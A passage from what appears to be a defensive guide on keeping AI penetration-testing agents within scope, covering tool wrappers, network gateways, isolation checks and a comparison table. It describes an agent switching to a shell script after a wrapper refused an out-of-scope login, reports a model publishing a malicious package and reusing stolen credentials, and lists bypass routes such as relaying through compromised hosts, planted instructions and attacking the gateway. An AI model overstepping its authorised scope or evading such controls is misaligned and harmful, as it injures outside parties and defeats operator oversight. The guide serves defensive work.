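The password works, so the agent tries it on 10.20.1.7, which is on the neighbour's network. The wrapper refuses the call and returns the reason. The agent then writes a script to try the same login from the shell. The kernel sends the traffic, but the gateway rejects it because no rule permits 10.20.1.7, so nothing reaches the neighbour's machine. The operator can also see from the two refusals that the agent tried to bypass its limits.

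If the script had made 500 password attempts on 10.20.0.15 instead, the gateway would have forwarded them all unless it had its own rate limit. To enforce the limit of five attempts, an operator would have to block the shell from that login service and let only the wrapped tool reach it.

### What these layers can miss

#### Relayed traffic

If a compromised machine in scope relays traffic to a forbidden one, the gateway detects only the permitted connection to the compromised machine. An operator can't always prevent this by banning pivoting, because some authorised targets can be reached only by pivoting, as in the network Yu and colleagues built. One of their testers told the agent to investigate the internal networks from a compromised machine in the outer zone, and the agent found more hosts and services.

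Yu and colleagues recommend checking tool calls against authorised targets and restricting network access through proxies or gateways. They don't report how many of the 505 overreach attempts started on compromised machines, so their results can't show how many a gateway would have stopped.

The client can temporarily block traffic from 10.20.0.0/24 to 10.20.1.0/24 at its own firewall, but this could interrupt legitimate work, and it hides a route that a real attacker might use. The payroll host would still need separate protection because it is on the same network as the authorised machines.

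Alternatively, the operator can allow only typed actions on compromised hosts. The agent would keep the shell on its own machine but could no longer run arbitrary commands on those hosts.

#### Harm without a forbidden target

An agent can also harm outsiders without connecting to their machines. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry. The package was there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not known about. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

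Those systems fetched the package themselves, but a gateway that permitted only the client's network would have blocked the upload to the registry. However, if an operator permits the registry so the agent can install software, an address check will also allow uploads. A read-only copy of the registry avoids this.

The same kind of harm can start on an authorised machine. If 10.20.0.30 distributes software updates to the neighbour, an agent that alters an update on that server can damage machines in 10.20.1.0/24 without contacting them. The rules of engagement should identify such servers, and the gateway should let only wrapped tools with limited actions reach them.

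#### Misconfigured or broken isolation

A gateway offers no protection if traffic can bypass it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic and its partner didn't discover the open internet access until July. Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Isolation can also fail when a model breaks through it, as in the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July.

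A hacking agent may be able to attack the gateway itself. The operator should keep the gateway simple and up to date, and should block the testing machine from reaching its administration page. If the gateway stops working, all traffic should stop.

Testing the isolation before each run can catch many mistakes. Davidovich and colleagues first check that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones work, then try several ways around the restrictions. If a required check fails, they discard the environment and start again.

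A penetration tester can do the same but isn't allowed to send test traffic to the neighbour. The operator can instead set up its own machine outside the scope and confirm that the testing machine can't reach it, including over IPv6 or from a program that another program starts. These checks are worth repeating during a long test because somebody may change the network. They cover only the bypasses the operator thought to try.

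### Four set-ups compared

The table assumes that the scope list is correct, the isolation works, and the agent can't change either. It covers only traffic to forbidden machines. "Wrappers only" means a fixed tool set with no general-execution tool.

| Set-up | The agent mistakes the target | The agent knowingly leaves scope to reach its goal | A target plants hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
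| Instructions only | Nothing blocks the traffic | The agent may obey, but nothing forces it to | The planted text may override the operator's instructions |
| Wrappers plus shell | Blocked if the agent uses a wrapped tool | The agent can switch to the shell | The planted text can tell the agent to use the shell |
| Wrappers only | Blocked if the wrapper identifies every target | Direct connections blocked; free-text commands on compromised hosts can still reach forbidden machines | Same as for knowingly leaving scope |
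| Shell under network enforcement | Direct connections blocked for every program | Direct connections blocked; compromised hosts can still relay traffic | Direct connections blocked, including attempts to send findings to an unlisted address; relays remain possible |
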